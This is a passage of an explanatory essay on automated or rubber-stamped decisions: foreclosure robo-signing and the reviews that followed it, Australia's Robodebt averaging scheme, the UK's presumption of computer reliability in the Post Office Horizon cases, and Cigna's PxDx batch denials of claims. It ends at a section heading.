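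Software contributed indirectly, before cases reached the courtroom. It let firms like Stern's file hundreds of cases a day and gave lenders a reason to discard paper documents, but the judges were not deferring to a computer's answer.

The judges' own remarks suggest a simpler motive. "What's there to talk about?" Cary asked the Wall Street Journal, referring to a borrower who had not paid in over a year. If a judge assumes that almost every borrower is in default, proof of who owns the note looks like a formality that is easy to drop when the docket is crowded. The court in *Ibanez* made the same assumption about default but still required proof of ownership.

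### The 2011 orders and the 2012 settlement

The first official responses to robo-signing relied mostly on servicers to correct the problem themselves. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told their servicers to review their procedures but did not require them to stop foreclosing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Bank of America extended its voluntary freeze to all 50 states on October 8, 2010, but announced ten days later that it would resume foreclosures in 23 of them. Ohio's attorney general, however, sued GMAC and one of its employees for fraud.

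On April 13, 2011, the same day as the order against LPS, federal banking regulators issued orders against 14 large servicers. Each servicer had to make sure that its sworn statements were accurate and that signers had the knowledge they claimed. It also had to employ enough staff for its workload, supervise its outside law firms and give borrowers a single point of contact. The servicers had to hire and pay independent consultants to review foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 and identify borrowers who deserved compensation. The orders imposed no fines at that stage. In a separate order against MERS, regulators found that it had not adequately supervised or trained the people who signed in its name, as Lapidus recounts.

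The staffing requirement mattered because a rule that signers must read every file, like GMAC's ignored 2006 directive, does little if they don't have time.

In February 2012 the five largest servicers, including GMAC's parent company, agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Only about $5 billion was cash. The servicers could earn credit for most of the rest by reducing loan balances, refinancing loans and giving borrowers other relief. About $1.5 billion of the cash went to people who had lost their homes between 2008 and 2011. Each received about $1,480 and did not have to prove that the servicer had made a mistake.

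The settlement also set detailed servicing standards and had an independent monitor test compliance. Servicers could no longer pay employees or contractors in ways that encouraged haste over care. In return, the states gave up most of their civil claims over robo-signing. The agreement did not cover criminal charges or investors' claims over mortgage securities, and it did not establish which past foreclosures had been wrong.

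States had some freedom in spending their share of the cash. Florida's courts administrator, Lisa Goodner, hoped to get $5 million of it to help clear the foreclosure backlog, according to *Foreclosure cases moving like mud*.

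## Did the false paperwork lead to wrongful foreclosures?

The settlement did not establish how many people had wrongly lost their homes. Servicers maintained that robo-signing had produced bad documents but hardly any wrongful foreclosures. Federal examiners had already gathered evidence on this in late 2010, when they visited the 14 servicers that would receive orders the following April, interviewed employees and read about 2,800 foreclosure files.

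### Evidence that the defects were mostly formal

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies reported in April 2011 that the borrowers in those files were seriously behind on their payments. The servicers generally had the original notes and mortgages, and most of the endorsements and assignments looked proper. When a file did not prove who owned the note, the servicer could usually supply the proof on request. Some law firms had even sworn that a note was lost when the servicer still had it and could have foreclosed without the false affidavit.

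Some affidavits misstated the amount owed, typically by less than $500 compared with the servicer's records. Nearly half of the errors went against the borrower, and servicers undercharged fees as often as they overcharged them. A scheme to inflate debts would have produced errors mostly in the servicers' favor, so this looks more like carelessness. A $500 mistake matters to a family trying to catch up, but it would rarely decide whether someone many months behind could keep the house.

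Examiners chose some of the files because the borrowers had complained, which should have made wrongful foreclosures easier to find. In most of these cases, an honest affidavit would probably have led to the same result.

### What the examiners could not see

The agencies acknowledged that they could not reliably estimate how many foreclosures should not have gone ahead. The sample was not random and averaged 200 files per servicer. Examiners picked some files using criteria such as complaints or a high local volume of foreclosures, and the rest by judgment.

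The examiners also did not analyze each loan's full payment history, so they could have overlooked payments that a servicer had misapplied before the default. The Taylors, whose bank counted their regular payments as partial, would have looked delinquent in such a review. The examiners also could not know about conversations that nobody had written down, such as an employee telling a borrower to fall behind to qualify for a loan modification. At most servicers, they found no clear trail connecting the amounts in court filings to the company's own records.

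Even in this sample, some foreclosures should not have proceeded. The agencies called the number small but did not give it. A few borrowers had filed for bankruptcy shortly before the foreclosure. Others were on active military duty and protected by the Servicemembers Civil Relief Act, or had been approved for a trial modification, a period of reduced payments that can lead to a permanent change in the loan.

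These borrowers had defaulted, and the amounts in their affidavits may have been correct, but default alone did not make a foreclosure lawful. Someone who read the whole file might have noticed a bankruptcy or a series of trial payments. Jeffrey Stephan, who routinely compared balances, could easily have missed both.

### The Independent Foreclosure Review

The April 2011 orders required servicers to hire consultants to find the harmed borrowers, a process that became known as the Independent Foreclosure Review. About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible to request a review, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2013) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. More than 510,000 requests had arrived by the final deadline in December 2012, and consultants selected roughly 300,000 more files themselves.

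The consultants checked who owned the loan, whether the foreclosure followed state and federal law, whether the fees were reasonable and whether the servicer had handled requests for help properly. They then decided whether any error had cost the borrower money. A file could contain 50 documents and more than 2,000 pages. One consultant used about 2,600 test questions and another used 16,000. A full review took up to 50 hours, while Stephan estimated that he spent five to ten minutes on a summary judgment affidavit. The consultants had far more to check than he did, and they had to reconstruct events that were sometimes years old.

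Progress was slow. By the end of May 2012, consultants had completed 11,939 of the 338,447 reviews then planned, according to the OCC (2012), the regulator of national banks. Regulators kept revising their instructions, and consultants told GAO that they had to write new questions, retrain staff and review files again.

The sampling was inconsistent too. Regulators asked for results accurate to within three percentage points at 95% confidence, but did not specify an expected error rate, which also affects the required sample size. Eight of the 14 consultant teams assumed a rate of zero, three assumed 3% and three assumed 10%. A team that expected no errors could check about 100 loans in a category. If 3% of the loans in that category had errors, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none, so a clean sample was good evidence of a lower rate. A single error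 called for further investigation, but GAO described another consultant that would investigate further only after finding five.

GAO thought a "baseline sample", drawn at random from all of a servicer's eligible loans, would have helped regulators estimate the total number of harmed borrowers and compare it with the number the consultants had found. Regulators did not require one. Most teams planned one anyway, but the samples ranged from about 100 to 6,500 loans. Regulators told GAO that they had designed the sampling to find harmed borrowers, not to report error rates.

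### Error rates from an unfinished review

OCC officials said in January 2013 that nearly 6.5% of the files reviewed had errors requiring compensation, then lowered the figure to 4.2% after requesting new data, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The OCC's *Foreclosure-Related Consent Orders Status Report* (2014) gave a rate of 4.5% for the 103,820 completed reviews, which made up 14% of the files then identified for review. The rate was 8.9% when errors that did not qualify for compensation were included.

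Error rates varied widely around the average. The rate of errors that caused financial harm was 0.6% at one servicer and 23.9% at another, which National Mortgage News' *OCC Offers Update on Compliance with Foreclosure Settlement* identified as PNC. The bank with the highest rate had finished 57.3% of its review, according to *G.A.O. Report Sees Deeper Bank Flaws in Foreclosures*, so a handful of early files can't explain the result. For Bank of America, the American Bankruptcy Institute cites a rate of 9%, but HuffPost reported on a letter in which Representative Elijah Cummings cited a document that put the rate at 60%. The two figures may cover different sets of files.

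None of these rates can safely be applied to all 4.3 million borrowers. Consultants had to read every file involving a bankruptcy, a protected member of the military or a referral from a government agency, and many other files came from borrowers who believed the servicer had harmed them. Both kinds of file probably had more errors than average. But consultants may have finished the simplest files first, which would have lowered the rates.

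In January 2013, regulators ended the review for all but three servicers. The OCC later reported results for two of the three, EverBank and OneWest. EverBank's consultant reviewed its whole sample and every borrower request, and found errors requiring compensation in 22% of the eligible mortgages. But 97% of those errors were relatively small fee errors, so roughly 0.7% of the mortgages had other kinds of error.

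By the end of February 2014, a consultant had nearly finished its review of OneWest, the bank where Erica Johnson-Seck had spent no more than 30 seconds on each document. It had confirmed that 10,781 of the bank's 192,199 eligible borrowers, or 5.6%, were due compensation. The payments averaged about $790. If most of these borrowers had lost a house they were entitled to keep, the average should have been much higher.

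The consultants' findings also raise doubts about how much harm the affidavits themselves caused. The OCC's list of the most common problems included wrongly denied loan modifications, failures to recognize bankruptcy protection, violations of the military law and incorrect fees. A careful signer might have caught the bankruptcies and some of the fees, but an affidavit about the amount owed would probably not have exposed a wrongly denied modification. The OCC blamed those denials partly on a rapid increase in requests that servicers lacked the staff to handle. In those cases, the bad affidavit and the wrongful foreclosure probably had a common cause, and correcting the affidavit alone would not have prevented the foreclosure.

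### Payments without findings

In January 2013, regulators ended the review for most of the servicers, and by August they had ended it for 15 of the 16 then involved. Truthdig's *Feds Replace Flawed Foreclosure Review With Vague Settlement* reported that the banks had paid the consultants more than $1.5 billion and that no borrower had received anything. OCC officials told reporters that the reviews were taking too long and that most borrowers would never have qualified for compensation. ProPublica had reported that the banks' own employees were heavily involved in the reviews, which were supposed to be independent.

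The 15 servicers agreed to pay $3.9 billion to about 4.4 million borrowers and provide about $6 billion in other relief, such as loan modifications. Servicers sorted borrowers into categories using facts about their loans, and regulators set the payment for each category, from $300 to $125,000. The original review had looked for actual harm, but these payments were based on what the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog called "possible harm" (Federal Reserve OIG, 2014).

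GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) concluded that the settlement total was generally reasonable after testing the regulators' main assumptions. Even an error rate of 24% would have led to a smaller total, according to *G.A.O. Report Sees Deeper Bank Flaws in Foreclosures*. OneWest's results also support this conclusion. The settlement averaged nearly $890 per eligible borrower, harmed or not, while OneWest's confirmed compensation averaged about $44 across all its eligible borrowers.

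Borrowers as a group therefore probably received more money, and sooner, than they would have from a completed review. But someone who had lost a house through a servicer's mistake received a payment without learning what had gone wrong. GAO criticized regulators for giving the public little information about how they set the payments. Regulators also gave up the best chance to learn how often foreclosures had been wrong when they ended the review.

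### Maine's *Greenleaf* ruling

Stricter procedure might help even borrowers who owe the money, because a lender that finds foreclosure expensive may prefer to negotiate. *Red Tape, Greenleaf* (Ahsin, 2021) uses a Maine court decision to test this.

In July 2014, Maine's highest court held that the state's standard MERS mortgage gave MERS the right to record the mortgage but not to assign it. Whoever owned such a loan had to get an assignment from the original lender before foreclosing. That could take a few months, or much longer if the lender had gone out of business. Loans outside MERS were unaffected. The legislature later protected past foreclosures and the people who had bought those houses, but kept the requirement for future cases.

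Ahsin compared 10,192 MERS loans with 21,353 other Maine loans from April 2013 to June 2016. All the loans were made between 2002 and 2007. The method, called difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than the other. A change in the local job market, for instance, should affect both groups and largely cancel out. Ahsin also checked New Hampshire, where the ruling did not apply, and found that foreclosure rates for the two kinds of loan continued to move together.

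Before the ruling, about 34 of every 10,000 MERS loans in Maine entered foreclosure each month. The ruling reduced that number by about nine, or 26%. Over the same period, owners sold about five more delinquent loans per 10,000 each month, an increase of 57%. The sales figure is slightly indirect because Ahsin counted transfers of servicing rights to companies outside the sample as loan sales. Ahsin found no significant rise in loan modifications, although the data did not include agreements that only gave borrowers longer to repay.

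Most owners sold the loans instead of negotiating. The exception was loans whose original lender had gone bankrupt, which made the missing assignment especially hard to get. Foreclosures on these loans fell four times as much as on other MERS loans, and sales did not rise. More borrowers stayed out of delinquency, which Ahsin interprets as informal leniency by the loans' owners.

The ruling at least gave more time to many of the borrowers whose loans were sold. Ahsin traced 106 of the sales in county records and found that the buyers had started foreclosure on only about a quarter of the loans, on average three years after the sale. Citing Gerardi and colleagues (2013), Ahsin also notes that such policies may only delay foreclosure.

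Delay helps a family that needs somewhere to live, but it also has drawbacks. The federal agencies warned in 2011 that long foreclosures kept house prices down and could leave homes empty and neglected. Borrowers may also stop paying if they expect no consequences. Ahsin cites a study by O'Malley in which delinquencies rose by 60% after a foreclosure moratorium in Ireland. In Maine, delinquencies did not rise significantly, perhaps because the ruling there was so technical that few borrowers had heard of it.

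The *Greenleaf* study measures the effect of making foreclosure more expensive. The ruling required one more document from the original lender, but it did not require anyone to check whether the borrower was in default or whether the amount owed was correct. The study therefore provides little evidence about the value of an accurate affidavit.

### Rare errors and missing records

Checking a file can be worthwhile even if serious errors are rare, as long as the check costs little compared with the harm it prevents. Suppose a signer earning $30 an hour spends ten minutes on each file, at a cost of $5, and a wrongful foreclosure costs the household $125,000, the largest payment under the regulators' settlement. If the check catches every wrongful foreclosure, it pays for itself when at least one case in 25,000 is wrongful. If it catches only one wrongful foreclosure in ten, it pays for itself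 when at least one case in 2,500 is wrongful.

The examiners could not have ruled out a rate that low with 2,800 files. Even if the sample had been random and contained no wrongful foreclosures, the true rate could have been as high as about one in 900, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below one in 2,500 would take about 7,500 random files with no wrongful foreclosures.

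This arithmetic leaves out the cost of delay, and it does not prove that a sworn affidavit is the best check. Many of the known exceptions involved bankruptcy or military service, and an automatic search for those might be cheaper and more reliable than having an employee read every page. But that search would not find a payment that the servicer had credited to the wrong account. Someone would have to compare the account with the borrower's own evidence, and in a large program it is hard to identify the few borrowers who have such evidence without making that comparison.

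Robo-signing also made the error rate harder to measure. If signers had checked each file and noted every correction, servicers would have had a running count of their mistakes. Instead, consultants had to search for them years later, often without records that clearly linked the affidavit to the account. The registry that White proposed would have reliably recorded who owned each loan, but tracking payments reliably would have required a separate record.

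## When people had to prove the computer wrong: Robodebt and the Post Office

A mortgage servicer at least had to swear that the borrower owed the money, even if the person swearing had not checked. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a calculation that could not show that welfare recipients owed anything, and demanded repayment unless they could prove it wrong. In Britain, the courts presumed that the Post Office's accounting software was working properly, so sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, had to show that it was not.

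### How averaging created debts

Australian welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and the amount they received depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services suspected that some were reporting too little. It built an automated system to find and recover the overpayments, going back to the 2010–11 tax year. Officials called it the Online Compliance Intervention, but most Australians know it as Robodebt. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), it worked in five steps:

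1. The system took the person's employment income for a whole year from tax office data.
2. It divided that figure equally among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight, and treated any excess as income the person had failed to report.
4. It invited the person to supply evidence against that inference.
5. If the person did not do so, the department demanded repayment.

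The second step is accurate only for someone who earned the same amount all year. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reports no earnings and receives $6,500. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns $26,000 by the end of the year.

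The system divides $26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 a fortnight while she was unemployed. That income would have cut her benefit to $50, so the system calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. She owes nothing, but the department asks her to return 90% of what she received.

Averaging can also understate a real debt. If a man claimed the same benefit all year and hid two fortnights of work at $2,000 each, he was overpaid $1,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, his $4,000 comes to about $154 a fortnight, and the system would bill him only $700.

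### Who had to find the payslips

A mismatch between tax data and the income a person had reported was a reasonable basis for asking questions. Before Robodebt, officers sought payslips to find out what the person had earned in each fortnight. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to supply them, sometimes for a job that had ended five or six years earlier. Casual workers, whose pay varied most, were the most likely to get a false debt and probably among the least likely to have kept every payslip.

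Someone who didn't reply therefore owed the money by default, much like a borrower who ignored a foreclosure suit. But no court had entered a judgment, and the department had no evidence of what the person had earned in any particular fortnight.

Some internal legal advice went further and assumed that a person with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income, which was a breach of the law and could bring a penalty. Averaging could not prove the debt, let alone the breach. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme called the inference "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage quoted by Self-Employed Australia, a lobby group.

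Between 2016 and 2019, Robodebt recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to the Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. That averages about $1,900 per person.

### Five years of legal warnings

The government had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. Human Services described averaging in an internal minute in June 2014 without mentioning any legal obstacle. According to the law magazine LSJ, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its own lawyers, who advised in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation".

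In March 2015 the proposal went to the Cabinet committee that approves spending, as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The summary given to ministers mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, so they could hardly have spotted the flaw, although they could have asked how the system would calculate the debts.

By the end of 2016, the scheme had drawn public criticism for inaccurate debts and possible illegality. Human Services paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 advice when she met them that month. The Ombudsman later received the advice with a false explanation that it concerned an earlier, different version of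 the scheme. Newer advice supporting averaging came with it. The Royal Commission found that this newer advice was wrong and resulted from pressure on the lawyer who wrote it.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the scheme resumed. The Royal Commission later said the Ombudsman's report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. The commission also criticized the Ombudsman's office for not seeking outside legal advice, which would have made it less dependent on the officials it was investigating.

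Some recipients did challenge their debts. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled against averaging many times, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the department kept using the method on everyone else. GMAC had done much the same after the Florida ruling against its affidavits.

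In 2018 the head of Human Services raised doubts about the scheme's legality with the department's chief lawyer. The government later sought the opinion of the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, who advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. In November, five years after the first advice, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone. It later canceled the debts that relied on averaging and promised to refund what people had paid.

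### Findings without prosecutions

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that averaging had often produced wrong results, broken the law and caused suffering to recipients and their families. Its witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission as writing that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* notes that the commission's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions.

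A sealed chapter referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister.

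It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It could make its own findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the law barred prosecutors from using some of the two officials' key admissions. A strict burden of proof protected the officials but not the people who received the debt notices.

### Section 69 and the presumption that replaced it

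British criminal courts once had a rule against taking a computer's output on trust. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party who wanted to use a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly at the relevant time, or that any fault did not affect the document. Like the American business-records exception, section 69 required the party offering a record to establish certain facts about how it was produced before the court would consider it.

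In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. The commission thought the section missed the main cause of wrong output, people entering wrong data. The section was also becoming harder to satisfy as systems grew more complex, and someone who had only received a printout from another organization might be unable to vouch for the machine that made it.

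Parliament agreed and repealed section 69 in a 1999 act. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have instead presumed that a computer was operating correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "'the computer is always right', unless someone can show it is not".

On paper the presumption is fairly weak. A defendant only has to produce some evidence that the computer may not have been working correctly, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working correctly. But the sub-postmasters found this evidence very hard to obtain.

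### How the presumption worked against sub-postmasters

Fujitsu's Horizon software kept the accounts of post office branches. Faults in it could show a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office treated these shortfalls as real, and sub-postmasters faced charges of theft or false accounting. *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* (Biles, 2025) links the failures to more than 700 prosecutions. According to the Ministry of Justice, courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters.

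In a typical case, the prosecution presented Horizon's figures and the court presumed the system had produced them correctly. The sub-postmaster could deny taking the money, but casting doubt on Horizon required evidence about the software, such as an error log, a technical report or a record of similar problems at other branches. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that such evidence was unlikely to be available without access to the system. Defendants lacked this access, which the Post Office and Fujitsu had.

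A single branch's accounts could not show whether theft or a software fault had caused an unexplained shortfall, because the shortfall would look much the same in either case. A pattern of faults would have been easier to see across many branches, but each defendant knew mainly about their own.

The presumption that a computer was working properly is reasonable in general, since most computers work most of the time. It is less reasonable for the cases that reach a prosecutor, because an investigator who starts with branches whose accounts don't balance is looking where a software fault is most likely. Suppose that software is right in 99.9% of branches each year and creates a false shortfall in the rest. In a network of 10,000 branches, that makes ten false shortfalls a year. If 30 other branches have shortfalls from real thefts, a quarter of the shortfalls that investigators look into are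 false.

The two sides also had very different resources. Lord Beamish, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said in a House of Lords debate that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money "to defend the indefensible" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

The authorities have since overturned the Horizon convictions. But the government's benefits department also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters, with the Post Office's support, and in July 2026 campaigners were still waiting for a review of those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

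### Would section 69 have helped?

Section 69 would have required the Post Office to give evidence that Horizon was reliable in every case, even when the defendant did not know what to ask for. That might have revealed known faults earlier. But a prosecutor could presumably have tried to meet the requirement with a standard statement from an employee who believed the system worked, which can prove as little as a robo-signed affidavit.

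An earlier Post Office system gives some reason for doubt. In the 1990s, before Horizon and while section 69 was still in force, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran on separate computers and relied on floppy disks. Beamish told the Lords that the disks were corrupted and the program was wrong. In March 2026 the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. The defendant had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the outcome. If the Capture convictions turn out to be wrong, section 69 was not enough to prevent them.

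### The case for keeping the presumption

Successive governments have defended the presumption mainly on practical grounds. The official position in April 2024 was that "almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent", so changing the burden of proof could hold up prosecutors and cause long delays. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister and former judge, developed the argument in February 2026, when several peers proposed going back to section 69. In her speech, published in Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, she listed evidence that courts receive every day: text messages, emails, vehicle-licensing printouts, doctors' records and the police's own criminal records. She said the criminal courts could come to a standstill if prosecutors had to prove that every computer involved was working.

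This is a serious objection to restoring section 69 as it stood, because computers now produce far more evidence than in 1984. There is little benefit in requiring a police technician to certify a phone before a jury can read a message that the defendant admits sending. But the objection does not justify a court presuming that disputed accounting software is reliable. Levitt accepted that the presumption can be an "enormous obstacle" for defendants, and she saw a much stronger case for change where a conviction rests only or mainly on a computer's output.

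Baroness Kidron treated the pervasiveness of computer evidence as a reason for reform. In remarks carried by Parallel Parliament, she asked how the law could leave such evidence "above the law". Other countries are stricter. In a letter that Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, described to the Lords, Levitt wrote that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered. Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict process for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot noted that criminal courts in these countries were still functioning, although he didn't say how thoroughly prosecutors there carry out the checks.

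The Ministry of Justice had suggested a compromise when it asked for evidence in January 2025. A new rule could cover output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or an automated fraud alert, but not material that a device only records, such as messages and photographs. The ministry also proposed excluding breathalyzer readings. A breathalyzer calculates a result, much as accounting software does, so convenience seems to have been part of the reason for excluding it. The ministry had warned elsewhere in the same document that driving offenses produce high volumes of prosecutions.

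### Reform in 2026

Reform has been slow under both main parties. In April 2024 a Labour peer signed Kidron's amendment to abolish the presumption. By December Labour was in government and the same peer was the minister answering a similar proposal, as Arbuthnot reminded her in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024). The ministry's request for evidence closed in April 2025.

In March 2026 the peers proposed a narrower amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, whose text Parallel Parliament reproduces. It would have abolished the presumption but still allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answered Levitt's fear of a standstill, since most printouts would be admitted without challenge. It would have helped less when a defendant pleads guilty because a challenge looks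 hopeless.

Levitt preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, and the peers withdrew the amendment on March 10. Arbuthnot accepted that she might be right, but said the plan left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable".

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The members approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. According to the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026), the draft was meant to encourage compliance with existing legal conditions for admitting evidence.

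Those conditions come from the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One section covers business records, and another covers a machine's statement that depends on information a person supplied. The second section requires proof that the information was accurate. This requirement would help if someone had typed in the wrong figures, but in many Horizon cases the software mishandled correct figures, and enforcing the requirement would not by itself reveal such a fault.

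The next set of rules, made on June 29, did not include the change. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026) amended many parts of the rulebook but not the part on hearsay. By then the bill had become law without abolishing the presumption.

### How much did volume matter?

Volume explains a good deal of Robodebt. Computers could compare tax data with fortnightly reports using little staff time, but a person still had to find out what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. The department avoided this manual work by handing it to recipients.

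However, the department chose to look back to 2010–11 and decided how many people to pursue, whereas Florida's courts were overwhelmed by foreclosures they could not turn away. The preface to the Royal Commission's report, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes a rushed scheme and public servants eager "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

Proper checks might even have been affordable. If officers paid $60 an hour had spent three hours on each of 400,000 cases, the work would have cost $72 million, less than a tenth of what the scheme recovered. Catching false debts would have threatened the budget more, because each one caught would have reduced the savings.

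The Horizon prosecutions were not mass processing, since 700 cases over the roughly 15 years in which prosecutors relied on the system is about one a week. At that pace, investigators had time to examine each shortfall closely, and courts had time to hear an expert. A lack of review time cannot explain why they accepted the figures. Beamish's account suggests instead that the Post Office would not admit its computer could be wrong.

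The volume of cases helped shape the rule the courts applied, which presumed that a computer was working properly. The strongest argument for this presumption comes from routine printouts in thousands of ordinary cases, where the computer's reliability is rarely in doubt. Courts applied the same rule to sub-postmasters, in whose cases the computer's reliability was the main question.

The changes also differed in their legality. Australian officials shifted the burden onto recipients without authority from Parliament and kept the advice against it out of the Cabinet proposal. Britain's Parliament repealed section 69 after a public consultation and a published report. This process gave critics a chance to object, but the repeal also meant that judges who trusted Horizon's figures were following the law. The Australian government had to stop averaging once it accepted that the practice was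 unlawful, whereas the British presumption is lawful and will remain until judges or Parliament change it.

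## Health insurance claims denied in bulk

In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can refuse to pay it on medical grounds. Patients have sued two large insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, arguing that software made these decisions and that the doctors' role was largely a formality.

### What the doctor is supposed to do

Health plans generally pay only for care that is "medically necessary". An insurer may apply this test before treatment (prior authorization), during a stay in a facility, or after treatment, when the bill arrives. The doctors it employs to review claims are called medical directors.

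Regulators told ProPublica that they expect a medical director to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's coverage policy and use medical expertise. Under California law, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues may refuse authorization on grounds of medical necessity. UnitedHealth's plan documents also stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the patients suing Cigna say their plans promised a decision by a medical director.

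A patient who disagrees with a denial can usually appeal to the insurer and then to an outside reviewer. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, did both after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

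### How Cigna's PxDx system worked

Cigna had refused van Terheyden's claim through PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software compares the procedure and diagnosis codes on a medical bill with Cigna's list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure. Cigna automatically pays claims whose codes match and sends the rest to a medical director as proposed denials.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed foreclosure papers for GMAC, had an average of 72 seconds per document, 60 times as long.

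PxDx was simple rule-based software, more than a decade old, and not a language model. In its answer to the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. PxDx compared codes with a list, which is a very basic algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word.

The software could not consider anything the codes left out. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims sent to them for denial did not even include the patient's race and gender. A doctor who spent ten minutes on a claim might therefore not have decided it any better unless Cigna also got the medical records.

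### Why Cigna had paid these claims before

Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built PxDx, said that Cigna had often paid small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. In a conventional review, a nurse screened the claim before a medical director looked at it. Former executives said that denying a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests being billed.

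In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It was paying every claim for the test without review. Its staff estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test. At a hypothetical $200 per denial, conventional reviews would have cost about $3.6 million a year, more than the savings.

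Before PxDx, Cigna had not carefully reviewed claims for this test. It had probably paid for some unnecessary tests, and patients had not had to prove anything. Under PxDx, a patient whose diagnosis was not on the list had to appeal or find a doctor willing to correct the bill.

Muney argued that unneeded care makes insurance more expensive for everyone, and that PxDx only identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. He said that hiring enough doctors to review each one would have added to the cost of medicine. This is a reasonable case for automating the search for doubtful claims. But a mismatch between two codes could also mean the doctor's office had entered the wrong diagnosis, or the patient had an unusual reason for needing the test.

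### Cigna's account

In a public statement, Cigna said it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care, and that doctors in its network were not supposed to bill patients for denied claims. Doctors could also resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code. According to Cigna, any savings went to its clients, such as employers, and its medical directors had no incentive to deny claims.

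Cigna also said PxDx automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked. If that rate held during the two months in the internal records, the 300,000 denials came out of about five million claims, and doctors received 4.7 million payments without waiting for a review. That would be a benefit, but Cigna could have paid the matching claims automatically and still had its doctors read the others. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, doubted that faster payment was the purpose. "They were paying all these claims before," he told ProPublica. "Then they weren't."

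### A doctor who "pushes the button"

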